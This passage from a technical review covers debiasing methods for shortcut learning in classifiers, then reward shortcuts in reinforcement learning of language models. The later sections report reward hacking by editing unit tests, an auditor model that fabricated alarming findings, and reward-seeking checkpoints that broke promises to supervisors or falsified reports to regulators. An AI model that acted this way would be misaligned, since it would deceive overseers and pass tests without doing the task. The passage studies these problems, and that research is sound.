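Several methods use a network's early mistakes to find conflicting examples, which works only if the network learns the shortcut first. *Learning from Failure* trains its biased network and its main network side by side, with a special loss for the biased one. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, give this loss as

$$\frac{1-p^{\,r}}{r},$$

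where $p$ is the probability of the correct label and $r$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The gradient is the usual one multiplied by $p^r$, so an example counts for less the more wrong the network is about it.

The shortcut-only model from the theory sections illustrates how strong this effect can be. With $q=0.9$ and $r=0.7$, its margin on aligned examples settles at $\log 9/(1-r)\approx7.3$ instead of 2.2, and the total push towards the core feature is about 0.12, compared with 18 under the usual loss. A network in this state would learn almost nothing more about the core feature, so the loss in effect keeps it at an early stage of training.

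Each example's weight in the main network's loss is

$$\frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B+\ell_M},$$

where $\ell_B$ and $\ell_M$ are its cross-entropy losses under the biased and main networks. If the main network is still untrained, a conflicting example gets a weight of 0.91 in this calculation and an aligned one gets 0.001. If the biased network had trained with the usual loss, the weights would be 0.77 and 0.13, and the 90 aligned examples together would still outweigh the 10 conflicting ones.

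Just Train Twice, a simpler method, trains an ordinary network for $T$ epochs and collects the training examples it misclassifies, called the error set. It then trains a new network on each example in the error set several times per epoch and on every other example once.

Yang and Dziugaite (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, propose SPARE, a method that groups examples by the network's outputs early in training and then samples more often from the smaller groups. They prove that these early outputs separate examples with the shortcut from the rest, and report gains of up to 21.1% in worst-group accuracy over earlier methods.

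Worst-group accuracy is a network's accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut it handles worst. Liu and colleagues used it to compare several methods. In their version of MNLI the shortcut is negation, and in CivilComments, a dataset for detecting toxic comments, it is the mention of a demographic group.

| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
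| Ordinary | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO, which uses known groups | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

### The right moment to stop

These gains suggest that a network's early mistakes contain useful information about the shortcut, but they do not show that the useful period is long or easy to find. When Liu and colleagues varied $T$ from 20 to 100 epochs on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high between 40 and 60 epochs and lower on either side. A network stopped too early presumably still misclassifies many images for reasons unrelated to the background. By later epochs, it has memorised many of the conflicting images and classifies them correctly.

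To choose $T$ and the other settings, the researchers used validation images labeled with both the bird and the background. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5% for Just Train Twice and from 78.0% to 44.1% for Learning from Failure. Neither method requires the shortcut to be labeled in the training data, but someone has to know what it is to decide when the first network has reached the right stage.

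Even at that stage, the error set contained many images that were not conflicting. It included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19.1% of the set. The paper's figures for the other groups imply that slightly more than half of the set were waterbirds on water, which are aligned, and that the set left out over 60% of the landbirds on water, which are conflicting.

The aligned waterbirds are probably in the error set because only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, so a network does well at first by answering "landbird", as Lim and colleagues saw in their experiment with smaller birds. Giving these images extra weight helps, since worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7% when they were removed from the error set. Part of the method's success therefore comes from correcting the label imbalance, and that part is not evidence about when the network learns the background.

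Liu and colleagues tested whether updating the error set during training works better than keeping it fixed. They recomputed it from the main network's own mistakes at regular intervals and retuned the settings for each interval. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% with updates every 50 epochs and 86.8% with updates every 30, but fell to 72.1% at 20 epochs and 77.1% at 10. Average accuracy was also lower at the two shorter intervals.

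Frequent updates probably did harm because the main network soon learns the upweighted examples, which then drop out of the error set, and the shortcut becomes useful again. A related method, CVaR DRO, recomputes the highest-loss examples at every step. On Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land among these examples varied between 1% and 10% during training, compared with 19% in the fixed error set. An example's loss depends on the network's current state, so a high loss late in training is a much weaker sign that the example conflicts with the shortcut than a mistake at the right early stage.

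### Tasks without a useful early stage

Qiu and colleagues tested what happens when a network learns the shortcut and the core feature together. They used a hard staircase task, with a shortcut of degree 10, a core feature of degree 14, $q=0.9$ and 60,000 examples. They also used the harder version of Domino, with $q=0.95$.

After every epoch, they paused the first network and applied Just Train Twice and SPARE to infer which examples were conflicting. If $A$ is the inferred group and $B$ the true one, the Jaccard score is

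$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},$$

which is 1 for a perfect match. On both tasks it stayed below 0.5 at every epoch. They then trained a second network with extra weight on the best group inferred at any epoch. Worst-group accuracy was 42% on the staircase and 53% on Domino, where guessing gives 50%, and they report no improvement from the extra weight.

A low Jaccard score alone would not prove much, because conflicting examples are rare. Suppose a network follows the shortcut on 90% of aligned examples and 90% of conflicting ones. Out of 100 examples with $q=0.9$, it gets 9 of the 10 conflicting ones and 9 of the 90 aligned ones wrong, so its score is only $9/19\approx0.47$. The error set that worked well on Waterbirds had a score of about 0.3, according to Liu and colleagues' figures.

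The failure of the second training run is more convincing because the researchers chose the stopping epoch using the true groups, which nobody has in practice. There was also room for improvement, since networks trained on data without the correlation reached core correlations of 0.76 and 0.70, or 88% and 85% accuracy on balanced data. On tasks such as parity, where reliance on the shortcut peaked early, the same methods found the conflicting examples.

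Qiu and colleagues also ranked the examples by loss. Conflicting examples tended to rank high, so the first network contained some information about them. But forming a group from the ranking requires choosing how many examples to take, which is hard without knowing the shortcut. On real datasets such as MNLI and CivilComments, all the methods they tested were poor at finding the conflicting examples, so the gains on those datasets in the previous table must have come from groups that also contained many non-conflicting examples.

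### One bias-only model for the whole of training

Other methods get their information from a bias-only model, which may see only the hypothesis or have too little capacity to learn much else. Let $b_i$ be the probability that it gives to the correct label of example $i$, and $\ell_i$ the main model's loss on that example. Reweighting minimises

$$\sum_i (1-b_i)\,\ell_i.$$

An example that the bias-only model confidently gets right receives little weight in training. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues generalise this with a weight of $(1-b_i)^\gamma$, where a larger $\gamma$ down-weights such examples more strongly.

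Product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales them so that they add up to 1:

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{b(y)\,f(y)}{\sum_k b(k)\,f(k)}.$$

Here $b$ and $f$ are the probabilities from the bias-only and main models. Training lowers the loss of this combination, but afterwards only the main model makes predictions. If the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability near 1, the main model gets almost no gradient from that example. If the bias-only model gives every label the same probability, the main model gets the same gradient as it would without the bias-only model.

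With two labels, multiplying the two models' probabilities adds their margins. In the 100-example calculation, a bias-only model that has fully learned the shortcut contributes 2.2 on aligned examples and $-2.2$ on conflicting ones. The pulls are then 0.1 and 0.9 from the first step, as in an ordinary model that has already learned the shortcut. There is therefore no push on the main model to learn the shortcut, but the push towards the core feature starts at 18 instead of 50.

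With a fixed bias-only model, this correction stays the same throughout training, even though an ordinary model's best shortcut margin shrinks as it learns the core feature. The consequences follow from the equation for that margin in the section on when the shortcut fades. For $q=0.9$, the main model's best shortcut margin is:

| Core margin | Ordinary training | Product of experts | Reweighting |
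|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.57 | −0.63 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.28 | −0.92 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.12 | −1.08 | 0 |
| Very large | 1.10 | −1.10 | 0 |

A product of experts gradually overcorrects because the bias-only model gives the shortcut more influence than the combined model needs. The main model cancels the excess by treating the shortcut as evidence for the opposite label. Reweighting avoids this here because the two groups, 90 aligned examples and 10 conflicting ones, each have a total weight of 9 at every stage.

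Real bias-only models are less clean, and experiments do not clearly show this difference. In *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, Lyu and colleagues used the same bias-only model for both methods. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs fell from 84.2% to 82.6% with reweighting and to 81.6% with product of experts. The larger drop with product of experts is consistent with overcorrection, but Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found almost no drop with that method (84.5% to 84.2%).

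They also train the bias-only model alongside the main one, so the bias-only model is weak at first and gets stronger. They report similar results for another team's concurrent method, which trains the bias-only model beforehand and then freezes it. Final accuracy seems to depend little on whether the bias-only model is fully trained when the main training begins. Neither version weakens the correction once the main model has learned the core feature.

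Mathew calls his debiasing method product of experts. On SNLI, it lowered agreement with the hypothesis-only model by the 5 points mentioned earlier and accuracy only from 89.30% to 89.10%. His formula, however, describes a form of reweighting:

$$w_i=\frac{1}{c_i^{\,1.5}+\epsilon},$$

where $c_i$ is the bias-only model's highest probability for any label, right or wrong, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. A conflicting example on which the bias-only model is confidently wrong therefore loses as much weight as an aligned one on which it is confidently right. This shifts attention to examples without a strong cue, but does not give the conflicting examples more weight relative to aligned ones with an equally strong cue.

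The reported weights do not match the formula either. For confidences of 0.38 and 0.91, the formula gives weights that differ by a factor of 3.7, but the paper lists 2.74 and 0.27, which differ by a factor of 10. Mathew also writes that the debiased model relied less on the bias throughout training. The curves cited for this plot accuracy, which cannot show how much a model relies on the bias, and the agreement figures cover only the finished models.

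### A bias-only model that changes with the epoch

Lyu and colleagues argue that a fixed correction doesn't account for changes in the shortcut's influence, because they found, using probes, that BERT's encoding of several cues varied from epoch to epoch. Their alternative uses contrastive learning, which pulls the representations of some pairs of examples together and pushes others apart.

For each training example, the method looks for partners with the same label and partners with a different one. Those with the same label come from a set of examples on which the bias-only model is confidently wrong, and the method picks the ones least similar to the original example. The partner with a different label is the one that looks most similar to the bias-only model. In epoch $k$, this is

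$$\arg\min_{j:\,y_j\ne y_i}\; d\big(\Phi_b^{k}(x_i),\,\Phi_b^{k}(x_j)\big),$$

where $\Phi_b^k$ is the representation from the bias-only model's checkpoint for that epoch and $d$ is the distance between two representations. Two pairs might both have full word overlap, for instance, but only one might be an entailment. Pushing them apart forces the main model to represent something other than overlap. The search runs again in every epoch with the matching checkpoint, so the chosen partners can change.

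To see which parts of the method mattered, Lyu and colleagues removed them and measured accuracy again:

| Training method | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 84.16% | 61.22% |
| Full method | 84.19% | 68.30% |
| Without the epoch-by-epoch choice of different-label partners | 83.54% | 65.79% |
| Without the special same-label partners | 83.94% | 65.88% |
| Without either | 84.57% | 63.24% |

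Choosing partners epoch by epoch adds 2.5 points on HANS compared with choosing them at random. The gain may not come from tracking the shortcut as it changes, because the two versions also differ in whether the partners share a bias. A single checkpoint of the bias-only model might have found equally good partners. To isolate the benefit of tracking, one would have to compare the full method with a version that uses the same checkpoint throughout, or one that uses the checkpoints in a random order.

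The two models may also be at different stages. The bias-only model is TinyBERT, a much smaller network than the main model, BERT. In its third epoch, TinyBERT might still depend on overlap while BERT has moved on to another cue. The schedule follows how the shortcut develops in TinyBERT, which may not match how it develops in BERT. Shinoda and colleagues found that models can switch from one shortcut to another during training, which makes such a mismatch plausible.

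### Retraining the last layer at different times

Last-layer retraining takes a network that has finished ordinary training, freezes every layer except the last, and refits the last layer, usually on data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. If this improves accuracy on conflicting examples, the earlier layers must already have encoded something useful about the core feature.

Qiu and colleagues applied retraining on balanced data after successive epochs and found the largest gains early in training, which their two-part model explains. At $q=0.9$ and a core margin of 1, the best shortcut margin is 1.57, so the margin on a conflicting example is $-0.57$. Retraining removes the shortcut's contribution and raises the margin to $+1$, which corrects the answer. At a core margin of 4, retraining raises the margin on a conflicting example from 2.88 to 4, but the answer was already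 correct. In this model, retraining can correct an answer only after the network has started to learn the core feature and before the core margin reaches about 1.42.

The timing of the gain therefore marks a period in which the network encodes the core feature but its predictions still follow the shortcut. The average size of the output weights shows what retraining changes:

| Last layer | Parity: core neurons | Parity: shortcut neurons | Staircase: core neurons | Staircase: shortcut neurons |
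|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.53 | 0.97 | 1.38 | 0.77 |
| Retrained on correlated data | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Retrained on balanced data | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

Retraining on balanced data almost eliminated the weights on the shortcut neurons. More surprisingly, retraining on data with the original correlation also helped in the parity task, raising the ratio of core to shortcut weights from 1.6 to 3.6. The shortcut still predicted the label in that data, so part of the original reliance on it may have remained from earlier in training, when the core feature was weaker. The retraining also used a heavy penalty on large weights, which could account for some of the change.

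This method worked on the two tasks where the early-mistake methods failed. Retraining on balanced data gave core correlations of 0.62 on the hard staircase task and 0.55 on the hard Domino task. No other network trained on the correlated data exceeded 0.56 and 0.38, respectively. The method has the advantage of balanced data, which requires already knowing the shortcut, but it does not require the shortcut and the core feature to emerge at different times.

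### Learning rate and the end of early reliance

Changing the learning rate can determine whether early reliance on a shortcut lasts, without using groups or a bias-only model. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* compares learning rates of 0.001 and 0.1 on coloured digits. Both networks focused on the shortcut early in training. The network trained at the higher rate later moved away from it, while a network trained at a low rate can keep using the shortcut and memorise the examples that conflict with it.

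The proposed mechanism starts when the network is following the shortcut. A large learning rate makes the outputs grow quickly, so the network becomes very confident, even in its wrong answers. Examples that conflict with the shortcut then dominate the loss. The paper proves that the ratio of their loss to that of the aligned examples grows exponentially with the size of the outputs.

The loss can give an exaggerated idea of the effect on training, however. Take the shortcut-only model with 90 aligned and 10 conflicting examples, and multiply its outputs:

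| Outputs multiplied by | Conflicting examples' share of the loss | Net push on the shortcut | Push towards the core feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 0 | 18 |
| 2 | 98% | −8.8 | 11 |
| 3 | 99.8% | −9.9 | 10 |

Overconfidence makes training push strongly against the shortcut but weakens the push towards the core feature. The loss on a wrong answer can grow without limit, but a single example's gradient with respect to the margin cannot exceed 1 in magnitude. In this simple model, confident mistakes would therefore explain why a shortcut shrinks but not why the core feature replaces it. A deep network may behave differently, because larger weights also increase the gradients in other layers. Resets like the one described in the first section could also give other features another chance to develop.

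Across several datasets, accuracy on balanced test data correlated strongly with the peak share of the loss that came from conflicting examples during training. This fits the mechanism, but a high learning rate could raise both figures independently. Limiting the loss on conflicting examples while keeping the learning rate high would be a better test. The networks also trained until they classified the whole training set correctly, not for equal amounts of time as the theories measure it, which is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Some of the difference might come from how far each network's weights had moved by then.

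### When another shortcut takes over

All these methods can appear to work when a network has only replaced one shortcut with another. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) tested this by planting two cues in each of six tasks: a particular word or number, and a match between the two inputs. They debiased BERT against the first cue only, then measured how often its predictions followed the second, where 0.5 means no reliance.

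| Task | No debiasing | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two numbers | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Compare two sums | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Divisibility of sums | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Logical "and" and "or" | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Pronouns that need common sense | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

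In all six tasks, reweighting and product of experts reduced reliance on the targeted cue to about 0.5 and increased reliance on the other cue. Confidence regularisation, which makes the model less confident on examples where the bias-only model does well, increased reliance on the other cue in only three tasks. Ravichander and colleagues write that debiasing "consistently" has this effect, but their figures support that only for reweighting and product of experts.

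Gradient starvation may explain this. Once the targeted cue no longer reduces the loss, the gradient towards the remaining features recovers, and the easiest of them gains the most influence. In the divisibility task, that was the second cue, since BERT never learned the task itself. Its accuracy on examples without either cue was 50% with or without debiasing. The researchers also removed the second cue from the data, and BERT still failed to learn the task. They measured only finished models, so it is unclear whether the second cue was stronger from the start of debiased training or became stronger only later.

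On MNLI, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues combined two bias-only models, one for cues in the hypothesis and one for overlap between the premise and hypothesis. This raised accuracy from 61.9% to 68.0% on HANS with product of experts, and from 77.6% to 78.6% on pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. Debiasing against the hypothesis cues alone improved only the second score. Combining the models helps only with shortcuts that someone has already identified, and both bias-only models act on the main model throughout training, whichever cue it is using at the time.

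## Reward shortcuts in reinforcement learning

The classifiers in the previous sections mostly learned from a fixed set of labelled examples, whereas in reinforcement learning (RL) a model produces its own training data. A language model typically writes several answers to the same prompt, a grader scores each one, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests, or a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. A shortcut here is any behaviour that earns reward without the model doing the task, such as editing the tests meant to check a program.

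In a labelled dataset, the alignment rate $q$ stays the same whatever the model learns, but in RL, a model that starts to use a shortcut fills its own training data with examples of the shortcut being rewarded. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the general problem that every update to the model changes the situations and rewards it encounters next, so the training objective keeps changing.

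### How a rewarded shortcut spreads

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives how the probability of a single answer changes when a language model trains on tasks with checkable results. Apart from noise, the change is proportional to the answer's current probability. The equation has the same form as the replicator equation, which biologists use to model how a gene spreads through a population.

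The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies the same idea to whole behaviours of a large language model. Let $L$ be the log-odds that an attempt shows the behaviour, and let $g$ be the behaviour's reward advantage, measured in standard deviations of the rewards within a group of attempts. In its simplest form, the equation is

$$\frac{dL}{dt}=\kappa\eta\,g,$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training recipe and $t$ counts batches. The average reward $R$ then follows $dR/dt=\kappa\eta\,\sigma_R$, where $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation itself. If all attempts at a prompt earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

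The Beam team fitted the constant on one run and used it to predict how much each component of the reward would rise in 318 runs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. With the same constant and measurements from before RL began, the behaviour equation also predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. These results are good evidence that starting frequency and reward advantage matter a great deal, but weaker evidence about the exact path a behaviour takes during training.

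In an invented example of what the equation implies for a shortcut, a model attempting a hard task solves 1% of the problems properly, cheats on 5% and fails the rest. A proper solution earns 1 and a failure earns 0. Cheating also earns 1 if the grader never catches it, or 0.8 on average if it is caught one time in five. Time is the number of updates multiplied by a learning constant, and the rewards are not rescaled.

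| Time | Never caught: cheating | Never caught: proper solutions | Caught 1 in 5: cheating | Caught 1 in 5: proper solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| 4 | 65% | 13% | 45% | 20% |
| 6 | 80% | 16% | 55% | 37% |
| 8 | 83% | 17% | 49% | 49% |
| 12 | 83% | 17% | 31% | 69% |
| 20 | 83% | 17% | 8% | 92% |

If the grader sometimes detects cheating, cheating rises and then fades, as reliance on a shortcut does in some supervised classifiers. If the grader never detects it, cheating and proper solutions keep their original ratio of five to one, because the reward doesn't distinguish them. The final mixture then depends entirely on what the model tended to do before RL. This case corresponds to a dataset with $q=1$.

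The calculation leaves out chance, which matters more in RL than in supervised learning. A cue in a labelled dataset is present from the first batch, but RL can't reinforce a behaviour the model never tries. If a behaviour occurs in one attempt in 1,000, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts will contain it. A rare but legitimate solution could also disappear by chance before it has earned much reward.

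Small early differences between RL runs can grow. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes 60 runs in which a small language model chose the reward for its own answers. All the runs used the same starting weights and the same prompts in the same order, yet the resulting models had very different personalities. One had learned to announce that its answer deserved full marks. Zhong calls this a toy project, and a model that grades itself is an extreme case of a weak grader, but the results suggest that a single RL run provides little evidence of which shortcut a model will learn in the next.

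### When the grader has learned a shortcut

A learned reward model can have its own shortcuts. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) outlines the standard recipe, in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from their choices, and the language model then trains against the reward model. Training the reward model is ordinary supervised learning on a fixed dataset, so the earlier theories apply to it.

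Answer length is a plausible shortcut, and reinforcement learning can turn even a weak preference for long answers into an almost universal habit. Suppose people chose the longer of two answers 60% of the time, and the reward model learned only that. It would score a long answer $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$ higher than a short one, and would never assign more than a 60% probability to people preferring a particular answer. But when a language model trains against this reward model, its log-odds of giving a long answer rise by 0.41 per unit of time. If half of its answers are long at the start, 98% are long after ten units.

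Developers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from its starting point, which would stop the growth in answer length at some level. Measuring length at successive checkpoints would show answers getting longer, but not whether length is a shortcut, since some questions need longer answers. Testing that would require comparing long and short answers of equal quality, which are the conflicting examples in this setting.

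Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, ran into a shortcut of this kind while training a language model to find hidden faults in other models. They first tried two rewards that scored each investigation separately, and the auditor learned to fabricate alarming findings or report conclusions it had not established. A reward based on comparing two investigations of the same model was more robust. They also had to include models without planted faults, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. These models serve as conflicting examples, since an alarming report about them is wrong.

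To track the auditor's habits, Rosu and Wang had a model summarise the strategy in each of 81,000 transcripts from different stages of training, and then grouped the summaries into 14 types. These summaries can reveal a shortcut that nobody thought to test for, but this depends on their accuracy.

### Does a model follow its grader?

A more general shortcut than editing tests or padding answers is to work out what the grader will reward and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and measures it at four checkpoints of one RL run. The model was a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 trained for capabilities, without safety training.

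Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader and a model that follows its developers behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore created a conflict between the two by fine-tuning the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, written as if the grader had a certain preference. They didn't state the preference in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test.

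A single invented preference would not be enough. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain coding style and begins to use it, the model may have inferred that users like it too. So each set of documents gave the opposite preference to another party: users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, European law. The researchers trained two copies of every checkpoint, with the preferences swapped in the second copy. If $R$ is how often a copy shows feature $f$, the gap is

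$$R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{other party does not})-R(\text{other party wants } f,\ \text{grader does not}).$$

A positive gap means that the model's output agrees with the grader. The main comparison used log-odds instead of raw rates so that features that were already very common or very rare could still show a change.

The experiments began with three harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Testing each choice in both directions for six pairs of parties took 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour rose from the early to the late checkpoints against all three other parties. The gap changed comparatively little in pairs that did not include the grader, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to any preference they read about.

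The change was larger in tests of honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can't complete the task without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise in about 300 attempts per condition.

| Checkpoint | Grader wants the task done, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task done | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
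| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.75 to 4.2. The early checkpoint already leaned towards the grader, since its 16-point gap is well beyond sampling error. The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed that honesty would earn reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed the same pattern.

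Counting explicit remarks about the grader would probably have missed most of this. On other tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two checkpoints from the o3 run reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30% and 32% of transcripts.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with RL until they cheated by editing unit tests. On one coding-style feature, the gap in the grader's favour averaged 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the averages were 15 and 2. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so these models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them. The check was less successful with a model fine-tuned to please users, which still sided slightly with the grader on three of four tests.

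The main limitation is that the evidence for a rise over time comes from one run of one model family. The rise was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. Most tasks were short, and the models did not always recall the invented facts while working. Højmark and colleagues considered whether later checkpoints might absorb the documents better or reason for longer, and concluded that neither explained the result.

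They also argue that differences between the documents, such as how believable they are, can't explain a change between checkpoints. That holds if the differences affect every checkpoint equally. But with more RL training, documents about graders might become more relevant to the model than documents about users, which would partly explain a growing gap. The flat results for the other pairs don't rule this out, because none of those pairs involves a grader.

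### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, examines why some traits become more common during RL. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a quantitative framework for describing the training pressures behind these changes, and tests it on several training pipelines and models.

The replicator equation gives a simple way to think about such pressures. If $x$ is 1 for attempts that show a trait and 0 for the others, and $A$ is an attempt's reward relative to its group in standard deviations, the trait's frequency $p$ changes at the rate

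$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\kappa\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,A).$$

In reinforcement learning, a trait can become more common without causing any reward if it tends to appear in attempts that earn reward for another reason. Removing a harmful trait may then require changing why those attempts earn reward.

*Physics of RL*, a blog post built around a toy model, puts forward the hypothesis that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. This could happen because variety changes how often each strategy gets a chance to earn reward. Suppose a local trick works in only one environment and starts at 1% of the attempts there, while reward-seeking works everywhere but starts at 0.001%. Both earn 1 and all other attempts earn 0. If training lasts 12 units of time, divided equally among the environments, the shares at the end are:

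| Environments | Local trick | Reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 61% | 24% |
| 4 | 7% | 58% |
| 12 | 1% | 62% |

A trick that works in only one environment is reinforced less often as the number of environments grows, while reward-seeking is reinforced in all of them. Similarly, in the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can come to dominate if the environments are varied enough, even if it starts out rarer than such tricks.

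The result depends heavily on how well learning transfers between environments. If reward-seeking in one environment gained only half as much from training in the others, its share with 12 environments would be below 1% instead of 62%. Comments on *Physics of RL* mention this condition and add that arithmetic probably transfers well without being reward-seeking. Careful work on the task the user intended would transfer too. Training in varied environments favours general strategies over local ones, but doesn't by itself determine which general strategy becomes dominant.

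More varied data usually helps against shortcuts in supervised learning because it adds examples on which the shortcut fails. In RL, it can also help against tricks that work only in particular environments. But doing whatever the grader rewards earns reward in every environment, so adding environments doesn't add examples on which this strategy fails. Højmark and colleagues similarly argue that a model that correctly anticipates the grader will still score well on added cases where the reward and the intended goal differ.

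### What carries over from supervised learning

A feature's availability seems to matter in both reinforcement learning and image classification. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on one or more tasks in sequence, in over 100 different ways, and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Salient features drove how the agents' goals generalised, much as the image classifiers of Hermann and colleagues relied on large or colourful cues.

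Earlier training also matters in both settings, but for partly different reasons. Pretraining can make a core feature easier for a classifier to learn. In RL, it also determines which behaviours the model tries and how often it tries each one at first. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses a simple model to study this effect, which it calls "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

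Training corrects some classifiers that rely on a shortcut, but this correction is less reliable in RL. In a labelled dataset, the examples that conflict with the shortcut remain available, and they have a stronger effect on the weights as the classifier becomes more confident in the shortcut. An RL model that cheats on most attempts produces few proper solutions to learn from, and if cheating earns full reward, training doesn't discourage it. The simulated robot that recovered poorly after long disruption had a similar problem.

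In reinforcement learning, too, a model can encode a feature without relying on it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Fable 5, in which probes found that the model represented environments that were easier to exploit differently from ones that were harder to exploit. This difference grew during training, as did signs of unspoken reasoning about graders. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model's internal activity away from its representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward, so it relied on that representation as well as encoding it.
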